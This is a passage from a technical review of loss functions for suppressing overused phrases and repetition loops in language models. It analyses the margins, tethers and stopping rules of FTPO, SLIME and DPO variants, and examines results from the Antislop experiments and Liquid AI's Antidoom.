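Using more alternatives also has drawbacks. D was 40% as likely as B at the start and is 75% as likely at the end. FTPO ignores the model's original ranking of the alternatives and only requires each one to pass the margin, so a poor alternative gets almost as large a share as a good one. The filter that selects the chosen tokens therefore has to exclude incoherent ones.

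Using a group also changes how the gap widens, because the loss divides the upward push among the chosen tokens but applies the full downward push to the rejected one. In the run where B is the only chosen token, A's logit falls by 2.7 and B's rises by 2.7. With three chosen tokens, A's logit falls by 4.4 and theirs rise by 1.1 to 1.8. With twenty, nearly all the widening would have to come from the fall in the rejected token's logit.

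### What happens close to the margin

Paech and colleagues describe the penalty as tapering smoothly to zero as a token approaches the margin. That is true of each weighted penalty before the averaging, but the formula as printed divides by the sum of the weights. With one chosen token, the weight appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels:

$$\frac{w\,\mathrm{softplus}(m - \Delta)}{w} = \mathrm{softplus}(m - \Delta)$$

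The push is then $\sigma(m - \Delta)$, which is 0.88 when the two tokens are level and still 0.5 just short of the margin. At the margin the formula is zero divided by zero, so any implementation needs a rule for that case, presumably one that sets the loss to zero. FTPO's push therefore drops from 0.5 to zero in one step, which is as abrupt as a hinge loss but starts from about half the push.

The pipeline's published configuration discards examples with fewer than four chosen tokens, so an example with only one shouldn't arise there. But a similar case occurs whenever all but one of the chosen tokens have passed the margin, because the last token then receives all of the weight. If it is 0.1 logits short, its own weight is only 0.05, but its push after the division is 0.52.

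The same division affects the rejected token. Every chosen token that still counts has a push of more than 0.5 before weighting, so the average push is also more than 0.5. The loss therefore keeps pushing the rejected logit down at half strength or more until the last chosen token passes the margin. One unsuitable token in the list can keep the example active long after the other nineteen out of twenty have passed.

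A developer who wants the push to shrink as the gap grows could divide by the number of chosen tokens instead of the sum of the weights. The push on a single chosen token would then be 0.37 at a gap of 1 and 0.03 at a gap of 1.9. This works only if the software treats the weights as constants when it computes gradients, as Mouiche and Bahi do with their gate. Otherwise the weight's own gradient adds to the push, and the total is still about 0.35 at the margin.

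Treating the weights as constants also matters in the printed version. If gradients pass through them, the loss can fall when a low-penalty token gains weight in the average. A token gains weight by moving away from the margin. After four steps of the run with three chosen tokens, B leads A by 1.97, while C and D lead by 1.59 and 1.28. Differentiating the full formula at that point gives a step that lowers B's logit by 0.27, even though B is a chosen token. B's lead over A still grows slightly, because A's logit falls by 0.33. The paper's definition doesn't specify whether to treat the weights as constants.

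The optimiser can also make the stop less abrupt. Hugging Face notes that Antidoom, Liquid AI's tool for removing loops, extends its DPO trainer with FTPO, and that trainer uses AdamW by default. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, so the weights keep moving for a few steps after an example stops contributing a gradient. It also rescales updates. When most examples have passed the margin and the total gradient is small, this enlarges the effect of the few that remain, which are the hardest to move past the margin.

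FTPO's users stop training early as well as using the margin. Liquid AI stops when the chosen tokens beat the rejected token in only 35% of examples. It reports that overtraining happens easily and that longer runs tended to degrade the model, often creating new loops. The published configuration for *Antislop* stops at 85%, with a warning that going further may be overtraining. Liquid AI's figure may be lower because its lists of alternatives are longer, and the loss takes longer to stop on an example with 20 alternatives. Its models and prompts also differed, so the comparison can't show whether list length is the reason.

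### SLIME's two margins and a floor

Afanasyev and Iov combined a stopping point with direct protection for both responses. Their loss, SLIME, uses no reference model and is the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_w\,\bar\ell_w \;+\; \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\ell_t - \delta)^{p}\big] \;+\; \lambda_d\,\max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

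Here $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of one token, $\bar\ell_w$ is the average over the preferred response, and $\Delta$ is that average minus the average over the rejected response. The first term is ordinary training on the preferred response, with $\lambda_w = 0.1$. It keeps pushing up the probability of that response for as long as the probability can increase.

The middle term acts as a soft floor on the probability of every token in the rejected response. With the paper's settings ($\delta = 1.25$, $p = 2.5$), it starts to matter when a token's probability falls below roughly 0.29 and then grows quickly. The upward push on the token's log-probability is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.9, 0.29 at 0.1 and 1.5 at 0.01. The term is included because a rejected response usually contains plenty of correct grammar and sensible wording, which training shouldn't make improbable.

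The last term widens the gap and contains both margins. Its push stops at the hard margin, $m_h = 1.5$, and a gate centred on the soft margin, $m_s = 1$, weakens it before then. The push falls from about 1.2 when the responses are level to 0.8 at a gap of 1 and 0.2 just before the hard margin. It then drops abruptly to zero, but the drop is smaller than in a hinge loss or in FTPO's formula.

The table shows their results. They fine-tuned base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on a third of a preference dataset and used the rest for preference training. MT-Bench grades answers to multi-turn questions. Arena-Hard measures a win rate, here against the answers of an instruction-tuned Gemma3-4B.

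| Model | Measure | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

Afanasyev and Iov conclude that SLIME consistently outperforms DPO and SimPO on both benchmarks, but only the MT-Bench scores support this. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher than SLIME on Llama, and SLIME's leads over DPO on the other two models are within the reported error of one to two points.

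They also removed one part of the loss at a time on Gemma3-4B. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21 without training on the preferred response, 5.74 without the floor, 5.80 without the soft margin and 5.90 without the hard margin. They used a single random seed, and when they varied the exponent $p$ from 1 to 3, the scores were 5.70, 5.86, 5.76, 6.15 and 5.66, which looks like random variation of a few tenths. Only the drop from removing training on the preferred response is clearly larger than that. This suggests that training on the preferred response contributes most and the stopping point contributes little.

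SimPO fell to 0.7 on Gemma, which Afanasyev and Iov attribute to "unlearning", their name for likelihood displacement. But they infer this from the benchmark scores and report no log-probabilities for the preferred responses. They also ran SimPO with the same settings on all three models, so bad tuning may explain part of the result.

None of their experiments involved suppression, and the floor would need to change for that use. In a final-token pair, the rejected response is only the unwanted token, so the floor has no good wording to protect. The distance term never pushes down by more than about 1.2, so with the published settings the floor would outweigh it once the token's probability fell to about 1.5%. After the gap passed the hard margin, the distance term would drop to zero and the floor would push the unwanted token back up. A developer might accept that for a word that is still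 sometimes right, such as " the", but probably not for a stock name.

### When both tokens sink together

The main objection to margin losses is that they limit the gap between two log-probabilities but not the log-probabilities themselves. Suppose that training leaves B with a probability of 0.74 and A with 0.10, or B with 0.0074 and A with 0.001. The log-probability gap is 2 in both cases, so the hinge loss, IPO, SimPO and FTPO's preference term give both the same value. In the second case, however, the model writes something other than A or B more than 99% of the time, and these losses don't limit what it writes.

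This can happen because the tokens share a hidden state, which other examples also change. If training could change each logit separately, it wouldn't happen with a single pair. The extreme case is the collapse in *ECHO*, where one common shift made both good and bad responses less probable.

A stopping point reduces the risk because it can end training before the rejected token becomes very rare. With B as the only chosen token, FTPO's preference term stops while A still has about 7% of the probability, well before the late stage where gradient ascent does the most damage. Stopping also means the weights move less in total, at least for examples that reach the margin early.

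But stopping can't repair damage. Once an example has passed the margin, its loss is zero, and it stays zero even if training on other examples then lowers the probabilities of its chosen and rejected tokens together. IPO's reversal doesn't help either, because it restores the gap between the two, not their individual probabilities. Mouiche and Bahi found that unrelated responses lost probability under IPO too.

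The usual fix is to add a term that does depend on the levels. SLIME trains directly on the preferred response, and SLiC combines its hinge with a term that keeps the model close to its earlier fine-tuned version. Training on the preferred response keeps that response likely, but on a final-token pair it also lowers the probability of every other alternative. FTPO instead uses tethers, which penalise changes in the logits relative to the reference model, lightly for the chosen and rejected tokens and more heavily for the rest of the vocabulary.

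## Keeping the rest of the vocabulary in place

To stop probabilities from falling during DPO, researchers first added terms that supported only the preferred response, whereas FTPO's tethers cover the whole vocabulary.

### Holding up the preferred response

In 2024, several groups added ordinary training on the preferred response to DPO, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

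The added term is a supervised anchor. In the same year, Pal and colleagues proposed a narrower one, DPO-Positive (DPOP), which applies a penalty only while the preferred response is less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -h(y_w))\,]\big)$$

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of a preference dataset. The preferred responses became less probable under plain DPO and more probable with either anchor, but the supervised anchor drove their probability towards 100%. The model drifted far from the reference model under plain DPO and with the supervised anchor, but stayed close to it with DPOP. Cho and colleagues attribute the drift with the supervised anchor to the anchor's size. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha =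 1$, this anchor pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and its coefficient does not shrink during training.

A smaller weight avoids this but has less effect. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 on Llama-3-8B and got the best result with 0.03. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general instructions, rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the unadjusted rate stayed at 21.9%. They picked the weight by its score on the same benchmark, so even this small gain may be overstated. Razin and colleagues had more success with a supervised term, which stopped the decline in refusals.

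Supervised anchors suit a preferred response that starts out probable and might become less so, but in suppression the chosen token starts out improbable and has to rise. In the four-token example, with A rejected and B chosen, the first step of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ raises B's logit by 0.05, while an anchor with $\alpha = 1$ raises it by 0.95 and lowers A's by 0.90. The anchor is therefore responsible for nearly all of A's suppression, and it keeps raising B until B has all the probability.

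DPOP has the opposite problem. In the tapestry example, its penalty would start only if "Mural" fell below its original probability of 0.0005, so for most of a run DPOP is the same as DPO. Cho and colleagues propose a loss that, at its default setting, guarantees the preferred response at least half its starting probability (0.00025 for "Mural"), provided the loss falls at every step.

Other recent work tries to prevent displacement without a supervised anchor. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* reports that a regularising term kept the likelihood of preferred responses roughly constant under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) computes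 each gradient at a slightly shifted copy of the weights. On Pythia-2.8B, a version of this method stopped the model's most confident response from gaining probability. It also made the rejected response's probability fall more slowly, which means slower progress when the goal is suppression.

### Penalising changes in probability or in logits

To hold all the tokens in place, training can penalise the distance between the model's whole distribution and the reference model's. The KL divergence is the usual choice. Measured from the reference model to the model in training, it is

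$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_i p_{\text{ref},i} \log p_{\text{ref},i} - \sum_i p_{\text{ref},i} \log p_i$$

Only the last sum depends on the model in training. The reference probabilities add up to one, so the softmax derivatives used earlier give

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = -p_{\text{ref},j} + p_j \sum_i p_{\text{ref},i} = p_j - p_{\text{ref},j}$$

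A gradient step therefore lowers the logit of any token that has become more probable, whatever the reason. This includes bystanders, the tokens that are neither chosen nor rejected. Suppose training lowers the logit of "Tapestry" by 9.6 and changes no other logit. The bystanders' combined probability then rises from 0.0095 to 0.94, only because the softmax denominator has shrunk. The KL penalty then pushes their logits down with a combined strength of 0.93.

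Paech and colleagues say they penalise logits instead to avoid this pressure on unrelated tokens. With $d_j = z_j - z_{\text{ref},j}$, a squared penalty of $\tfrac12 \sum_j d_j^2$ has the derivative $d_j$ with respect to $z_j$. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero for a token whose logit hasn't moved, however much its probability has changed.

The KL divergence in DPO's original objective runs in the other direction, from the model in training to the reference model. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on collecting preference data, gives the general gradient for this direction. For a softmax, it works out to

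$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\partial z_j} = p_j\Big(\log\frac{p_j}{p_{\text{ref},j}} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The table compares the penalties in the four-token example after FTPO's preference term has put B ahead of A. At that point A's logit has fallen by 2.67, B's has risen by 2.67, and C and D haven't moved. Each entry is the amount a step on the penalty alone would add to the logit, with $\eta = 1$.

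| Penalty | A (rejected) | B (chosen) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, reference to model | +0.83 | −0.82 | −0.006 | −0.004 |
| KL, model to reference | +0.36 | −0.48 | +0.076 | +0.051 |
| Squared logits | +2.67 | −2.67 | 0 | 0 |

Both KL penalties move C and D, but in opposite directions. The reference-to-model penalty pushes them only slightly here because most of the probability that A lost went to B. It pushed much harder in the tapestry case because no chosen token rose to absorb the freed probability. So the objection to KL is strongest when training mainly pushes the rejected token down, as FTPO does when an example has many chosen tokens.

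The pressure may also not be harmful. If the logit for "Tapestry" falls and no other logit changes, every bystander becomes about 99 times as probable, including words that make no sense in the sentence. Unlike a logit penalty, a KL penalty discourages this. Paech and colleagues don't report testing a KL penalty in place of their logit tethers, so their case for logits rests on the argument alone.

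A squared logit penalty also penalizes a uniform shift of all the logits, even though such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. This limits how the weights can move, for no benefit at that position. A KL penalty is unaffected by the shift. Luo and colleagues prove that a uniform shift is the only direction in which the usual training loss has no curvature. A developer could remove this part of the penalty by subtracting the average deviation from every $d_j$ before squaring.

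The squared penalty also does not depend on how probable a token is. A one-logit change adds the same penalty for a plausible word as for a fragment of a foreign script that has almost no chance of appearing at that position. Penalizing changes to the fragment can still be useful, because every prompt uses the same output embeddings and the fragment may be a likely token somewhere else.

### FTPO's two tethers

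FTPO uses one squared penalty for the chosen and rejected tokens, which form the target set $T$, and another for the set $N$ of all other tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max(|d_j| - \tau,\, 0)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} d_j^2$$

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_{\text{target}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_{\text{nontarget}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$$

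In the published configuration for gemma-3-12b, target logits can move by up to $\tau = 0.5$ in either direction without penalty. Beyond that, the target tether applies with a weight of 0.05. The tether on all other tokens penalizes any movement, with a weight of 0.4. Because both tethers act on the logits themselves, lowering the logits of a chosen and a rejected token together by more than $\tau$ is penalized, which it wouldn't be under a margin loss alone.

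Paech and colleagues describe the design as giving the target tokens freedom and anchoring the rest strongly. The weights, 0.05 for the targets and 0.4 for the rest, fit that description, but each tether is an average over its own set of tokens, and the sets differ greatly in size. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, while an example with four chosen tokens has only five targets. The table shows how much various movements add to the loss for such an example.

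| Movement | Added to the loss |
|---|---|
| One bystander rises by 5 logits | 0.00004 |
| Ten bystanders rise by 5 logits each | 0.0004 |
| Every bystander moves by 0.5 logits | 0.1 |
| Every bystander moves by 1 logit | 0.4 |
| The rejected token falls by 5 logits | 0.2 |

The tether on the rest of the vocabulary strongly limits collective drift but does almost nothing to stop a single bystander token from becoming a rival. A rise of 5 logits would take a bystander from a probability of 0.5% to 43% if no other logit changed, yet the tether would barely penalize it. The penalty for the same movement by the rejected token is about 5,300 times as large.

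That may be less of a flaw than it looks, because the preference term doesn't push on bystander logits directly. They move only through the shared weights. If the output embeddings stay fixed and the hidden state moves by $\delta$, each bystander's logit changes by $\langle W_j, \delta\rangle$, and the penalty becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \langle W_j, \delta \rangle^2$$

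Movements that change much of the vocabulary are penalised heavily, probably including a common shift like the one in *ECHO*. A movement that affects only a few similar words is barely penalised, so if "Nadia" is a chosen token and a stock name with a similar embedding isn't on the list, that name can rise along with "Nadia".

Liquid AI reports that other tokens can start to trigger loops after a first round of training, and it recommends further rounds to deal with them. This may happen because the first round didn't restrain competing tokens. The model may also be getting past the old loops and reaching places where it was already likely to get stuck.

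To keep any single rival token from rising too far, a developer could add a penalty averaged over only the most probable bystanders. If that average covered 200 tokens and the weight stayed at 0.4, a 5-logit rise in one of them would add 0.05 to the loss, over a thousand times as much as before. Nobody seems to have tried this with FTPO.

The target tether is weak while the preference term is active. With five targets, the tether pulls back with a strength of 0.07 on a rejected token that has fallen by 4 logits, while the preference term pushes that token down with a strength of at least 0.5 until the last chosen token passes the margin. Once the preference term switches off, only the tether still acts directly on the targets, pulling them back towards their starting logits. This may be why removing the tether badly damaged the model's writing.

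Both tethers act only at the positions in the training examples, where an unwanted phrase began. They don't directly constrain what the model predicts in the rest of a story or in reply to a maths question. The retain loss in unlearning explicitly covers other text, but FTPO relies on the assumption that small changes at the trained positions imply small changes elsewhere.

### Which weights to train

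Training only part of the network gives other text some protection. Paech and colleagues froze everything except the last five layers and the output head (the matrix of output embeddings), to disturb the original weights as little as possible. For a given text, everything the network computes before those five layers stays the same.

Llama-3.3-70B was prone to repetition after preference training, so only its output head was trained. This keeps the hidden state fixed, which by Razin and colleagues' proof rules out displacement of the chosen token, at least in their single-example setting. But the head can only reweight features already in the final hidden state, so it is less able to lower a word's probability in one context and leave it alone in others. Suppression reached only 66%, compared with 83% to 92% for the Gemma models, though differences between the models may account for some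 of the gap.

Liquid AI trained adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices as well as the output head, and also reported minimal degradation. Freezing the early layers therefore doesn't seem essential, but neither group compared training with and without frozen early layers on the same model.

The preference for a high adapter rank is harder to explain, because a higher rank allows larger departures from the original weights. A likely reason is that a low rank forces different examples to share the same changes. An adapter of rank $r$ on the output head changes the logits by

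$$\Delta z = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \langle a_k, h\rangle\, b_k$$

where each $b_k$ is a fixed pattern of changes across the vocabulary, and $\langle a_k, h \rangle$ sets how strongly that pattern applies in the current context. With a rank of 1, every context gets the same pattern, scaled up or down. Lowering "Elara" in one story would then also change whatever the adapter had learned to change for "flickered" in another. A rank of 256 lets the adapter combine 256 patterns and keep such cases further apart. Neither group published figures for different ranks.

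### Balancing the data and stopping early

Downsampling the most frequently rejected tokens, such as " the" in Liquid AI's loops, limits any shared shift from rejecting the same token thousands of times. The *Antislop* configuration sets the downsampling strength to 0.8 for rejected tokens and 0.2 for chosen tokens, on a scale where 0 is off and 0.9 is strong. Evening out the chosen tokens should also make any one alternative less likely to become the next cliché.

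Using several chosen tokens spreads the freed probability, and it also lets the target tether restrain each of them. A plausible alternative left off the list is a bystander, and almost nothing restrains it individually. If it is on the list, the preference term raises it only until it passes the margin, and the target tether then pulls it back.

Early stopping limits the whole run, while the margin limits each example. In the examples still unsolved near the end, the rejected token started with the largest lead, and it may sometimes be the right word, as "Tapestry" is in an essay about tapestries. Solving these examples requires the largest changes to the shared weights and brings the least benefit.

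The table lists the settings, and whether Paech and colleagues published results from varying each one separately.

| Safeguard | Paech and colleagues | Liquid AI | Tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether on chosen and rejected tokens | 0.05, beyond 0.5 logits | used, weight unstated | yes |
| Tether on all other tokens | 0.4 | used, weight unstated | no |
| Chosen tokens per example | at least 4 | up to 20 | no |
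| Layers trained | last 5 and output head | all, and output head | no |
| Adapter rank | 256 | 128 to 256 | no figures published |
| Downsampling of frequent offenders | 0.8 | used, strength unstated | no |
| Share of examples won at stopping | 85% | 35% | yes |

Liquid AI gives no scores for the longer runs that led it to choose a 35% stopping point. Samuel Paech is the lead author of *Antislop* and also wrote Liquid AI's post, so choices that appear in both are not independent confirmation.

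## What experiments on trained suppression found

Most of the direct evidence on trained suppression comes from the *Antislop* experiments, which Paech and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They trained three open models, gemma-3-12b, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, to avoid lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns. The published settings for the 2,000-pattern list specify 1,000 overused words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences.

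To measure suppression, the researchers had models write 1,000 stories from prompts outside the training set and compared how often the listed patterns appeared before and after training. GPT-5 scored the writing on a short rubric. The models also wrote much longer stories over several turns, of about 30,000 tokens, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded. Repetition shows up more easily in stories of this length. The researchers tested unrelated abilities with two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

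### FTPO and DPO on the same data

Paech and colleagues trained some copies of gemma-3-12b with FTPO and others with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, using the same final-token pairs. Each run made at most one pass through the data and stopped early if preference accuracy, the share of training examples in which the chosen tokens beat the rejected one, reached 85%. In the table, diversity is an average of several counts of distinct words and phrases, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

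| Model | Suppression (%) | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0 | 88.8 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9 | 87.6 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5 | 88.0 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 88.9 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 84.7 |
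| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9 | 86.1 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1 | 86.4 |

With 8,000 patterns, the two methods suppressed almost equally well, so their damage is easy to compare. DPO lowered writing quality by 13 points, the long-story score by almost half and diversity by a quarter. FTPO barely changed either writing score and lowered diversity by 5%. With the shorter lists, FTPO suppressed about ten points more than DPO and still did less damage.

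The backtracking sampler removed every listed pattern from the same model's output without changing its weights, and the writing score rose slightly. The missing phrases therefore can't explain DPO's decline, and DPO must have changed something else that the writing depended on. Token banning also leaves the weights unchanged, but it blocks so many unrelated words that the score fell to 28 with 8,000 patterns. The output had spelling and grammar errors, severe repetition and incoherent passages.

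FTPO's clearest loss was on MMLU, where the 2,000-pattern model scored 3.1 points below the original. That difference could be noise, depending partly on how many questions the test used. According to the paper's abstract, FTPO maintains or improves performance on such tests. This fits the 8,000-pattern model's results but somewhat overstates those of the other two models.

DPO and FTPO both lost the most on MMLU and GSM8K with the shortest list and the least with the longest, while DPO's writing got worse as the list grew. Writing scores and knowledge tests are therefore poor substitutes for each other. DPO's MMLU score was about two points below FTPO's at every list length. Something about the training sets probably affected both methods, since their MMLU and GSM8K scores rose together as the list grew.

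### Whether the comparison is fair to DPO

Unlike DPO, FTPO has a stopping margin, two tethers and several chosen tokens per example, so the main comparison can't show which of these matters. The training targets differed even on the shared data, because DPO raises one chosen token per example and FTPO raises all of them, usually four or more.

Training towards a single alternative can make that alternative dominant, and this alone might explain much of DPO's loss of diversity. An FTPO run with a single chosen token would separate this effect from those of the margin and the tethers, but Paech and colleagues don't report one.

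The stopping point in the main comparison also favours FTPO. In a separate experiment with 1,000 patterns, gemma-3-12b was trained to increasingly high preference accuracies, with learning rates scaled so that both methods needed about the same number of examples to reach each target. Writing quality held almost to 100% accuracy with FTPO but fell sharply after 40% with DPO. In the main comparison, the target for both methods was more than twice that 40%. A developer using DPO would probably notice the damage, stop earlier and accept weaker suppression.

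Paech and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing DPO with $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 on a list of 1,000 patterns. With $\beta = 1.0$, DPO suppressed 74.7% of the patterns and lost less than 1% of its output quality. FTPO suppressed 94.4% on the same data, also with a loss below 1%. DPO can therefore avoid the damage, but at these settings it then leaves four or five times as many unwanted phrases in the text as FTPO does.

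The arithmetic of DPO's push suggests why. In the tapestry example, the rejected token starts 7.6 logits ahead. With $\beta = 1$, by the time training has closed that gap, the push has dropped to

$$\sigma(-7.6) \approx 0.0005$$

which is a thousandth of its starting strength of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, it still has 64% of its starting strength at that point. A large $\beta$ thus protects the model by nearly halting the push, and for the most strongly preferred tokens this happens before an alternative has overtaken them. FTPO's absolute margin avoids this.

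The writing scores come from language models, which is another reason for caution. Five of the rubric's six items cover spelling and grammar, formatting errors, coherence, consistent tense and perspective, and repetition, and the sixth covers overall quality. A steady score is good evidence that the prose hasn't broken down, but little evidence about whether readers would enjoy it more. Paech and colleagues ask for replication with human raters. Paech also designed both the method and one of its main tests, the long-story benchmark.

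Judge errors can't explain the whole gap, though. Suppression and diversity are counted directly rather than judged, and DPO did worse on both in every pairing.

The suppression rate also misses some repetition, because it counts only patterns on the list. If a model replaces "Elara" with the same other name in every story, the rate still looks excellent. FTPO's diversity scores suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. Paech and colleagues also ranked the 200 most overused words and phrases in each model's writing and found that their FTPO-trained Gemma was closer to human authors than any other model in the comparison. However, the training targeted the kind of words that this ranking is built on, which makes the result less impressive.

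### Removing the safeguards one at a time

Paech and colleagues also ran ablations that each changed one FTPO setting and kept the rest, so these results are more informative about causes. They trained gemma-3-12b on 10,000 examples and stopped at 95% preference accuracy instead of 85%. The last three columns of the table show the average change in logits from the reference model.

| Setting | Writing quality | Suppression (%) | Examples used (%) | Chosen | Rejected | Others |
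|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.8 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Default FTPO | 67.9 | 84.5 | 66 | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 19.6 | 98.2 | 37 | +1.48 | −7.02 | −0.35 |
| No tether on chosen and rejected tokens | 39.7 | 94.5 | 46 | −2.91 | −8.31 | −3.17 |
| Tether of 0.4 instead of 0.05 | 69.7 | 55.9 | 100 | +1.18 | −1.50 | +0.07 |

Raising the margin did the most harm. Quality fell by 71%, from 67.8 to 19.6, and the model repeated single words. Removing the tether lowered quality by 42%. These figures come from Paech and colleagues' table, but in their text they attribute the 71% fall to removing the tether.

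The 98% suppression in the collapsed model doesn't count as a success, because a page of one repeated word contains hardly any banned phrases. A suppression rate therefore means little without a quality score. The same problem may inflate DPO's suppression rate in the main comparison, because some of its text had also degraded.

In the run without the tether, logits sank in a way that a margin loss can't detect. The average gap between chosen and rejected tokens widened by 5.4 logits, close to the 5.2 under the default settings. But the chosen tokens' logits fell by 2.9 when they would normally have risen, and those of the remaining vocabulary fell by 3.2. This is the study's best evidence for controlling the levels of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

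One thing about this run is hard to explain. The tether on all other tokens was still active, with a weight of 0.4. By the published formula, an average fall of 3.17 logits should add at least

$$0.4 \times 3.17^2 \approx 4.0$$

to the loss on an average example. A chosen token that has just drawn level with the rejected one contributes only about 2.1 through the preference term. Training would normally find a cheaper way to widen the gap, so the run may have become unstable. The code may also balance the terms differently from the paper. Paech, in *Auto-Antislop*, the instructions for the released pipeline, lists a scale of 0.1 on the preference term that is missing from the paper's formula. If that scale simply shrinks the term, the large drift is even more puzzling.

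Paech and colleagues believe that FTPO does less damage than DPO mainly because it keeps the logits close to the reference model's. The ablations only partly support this. With the larger margin, logits in the rest of the vocabulary moved by 0.35 on average, hardly more than the 0.26 under the default settings, yet that model did far worse than the one in which they moved by 3.17.

An average like this can miss a lot, because rises and falls cancel out and a few large changes barely affect it when it includes more than 200,000 small ones. If it covers only the positions in the training examples, it also misses changes in the rest of a story. The model with the larger margin reached 95% accuracy after only 37% of the examples, so the number of training steps can't explain its collapse either.

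Strengthening the tether instead raised writing quality slightly above the original, but even after the full pass through the data, the model reached only 74% preference accuracy and suppressed just 56% of the patterns. FTPO, like DPO, trades suppression against stability. The default tether balanced the two well on gemma-3-12b, but a developer would have to retune it for another model.

### Other models and prompts

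The published results include DPO only for Gemma, so the evidence that FTPO outperforms DPO comes from one model. The results compare the other two models with their untrained originals. Mistral-Small-3.2 suppressed 89% of 1,000 patterns, while its writing score rose from 72.9 to 74.6. Its MMLU and GSM8K scores fell by half a point or less.

Paech and colleagues trained only the output head of Llama-3.3-70B to keep the model from falling into repetition, and suppression reached 66%. Its writing quality score fell from 64.3 to 63.2, and its long-story score fell by 1.2 points. The experiment doesn't show what full FTPO would have done to this model, but the need for a gentler version suggests that full FTPO risked damaging it.

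According to Paech, some models degrade more easily than others and may need a lower stopping threshold than the usual 80% to 90%. The best choice of weights to train also seems to vary by model, and training only the output head is the least invasive option.

Paech and colleagues found a similar pattern of suppression and quality for Gemma on a different collection of writing prompts, though the uncertainty was larger because there were only 96 prompts.

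Another experiment tested whether a model could still use a banned phrase when required, by asking for a 500-word story that included the phrase exactly three times. With the ban strength at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories and allowed them freely when the prompt required them. A model that can no longer write the phrase at all would score well on an ordinary suppression measure but fail this test.

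Paech and colleagues don't report an FTPO model trained against constructions such as "it's not X, it's Y". The sampler removed these completely from qwen3-4b's output by matching them with a search pattern. They may be harder to suppress with FTPO, because they often begin with an ordinary word like "not" that the model still needs in most other contexts.

### Training against loops at Liquid AI

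The other main body of evidence is Liquid AI's account of Antidoom, which is again Paech's own report on his method.

Antidoom generates answers at low temperature to prompts likely to cause loops. It counts a passage as a loop if the passage repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters. The first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token, and plausible alternatives at that position become the chosen tokens. For LFM2.5-2.6B, collecting 20,000 such pairs took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took another one to two hours on one GPU. Most developers who can fine-tune a model could afford to do this.

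The share of completions with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in the early version of LFM2.5-2.6B. In Qwen3.5-4B, under greedy decoding, it fell from 22.9% to 1%.

Liquid AI's 35% stopping point, beyond which training tended to create new loops, is well below *Antislop*'s 85%, but the two tasks differ. A looping model returns to the opening token on every repetition, so it may get several chances to leave the loop, but a cliché harms the text the first time it appears.

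One round was not always enough, and the further rounds that Liquid AI recommends reduced looping further. In effect, each round fixes the failures that the previous model produced.

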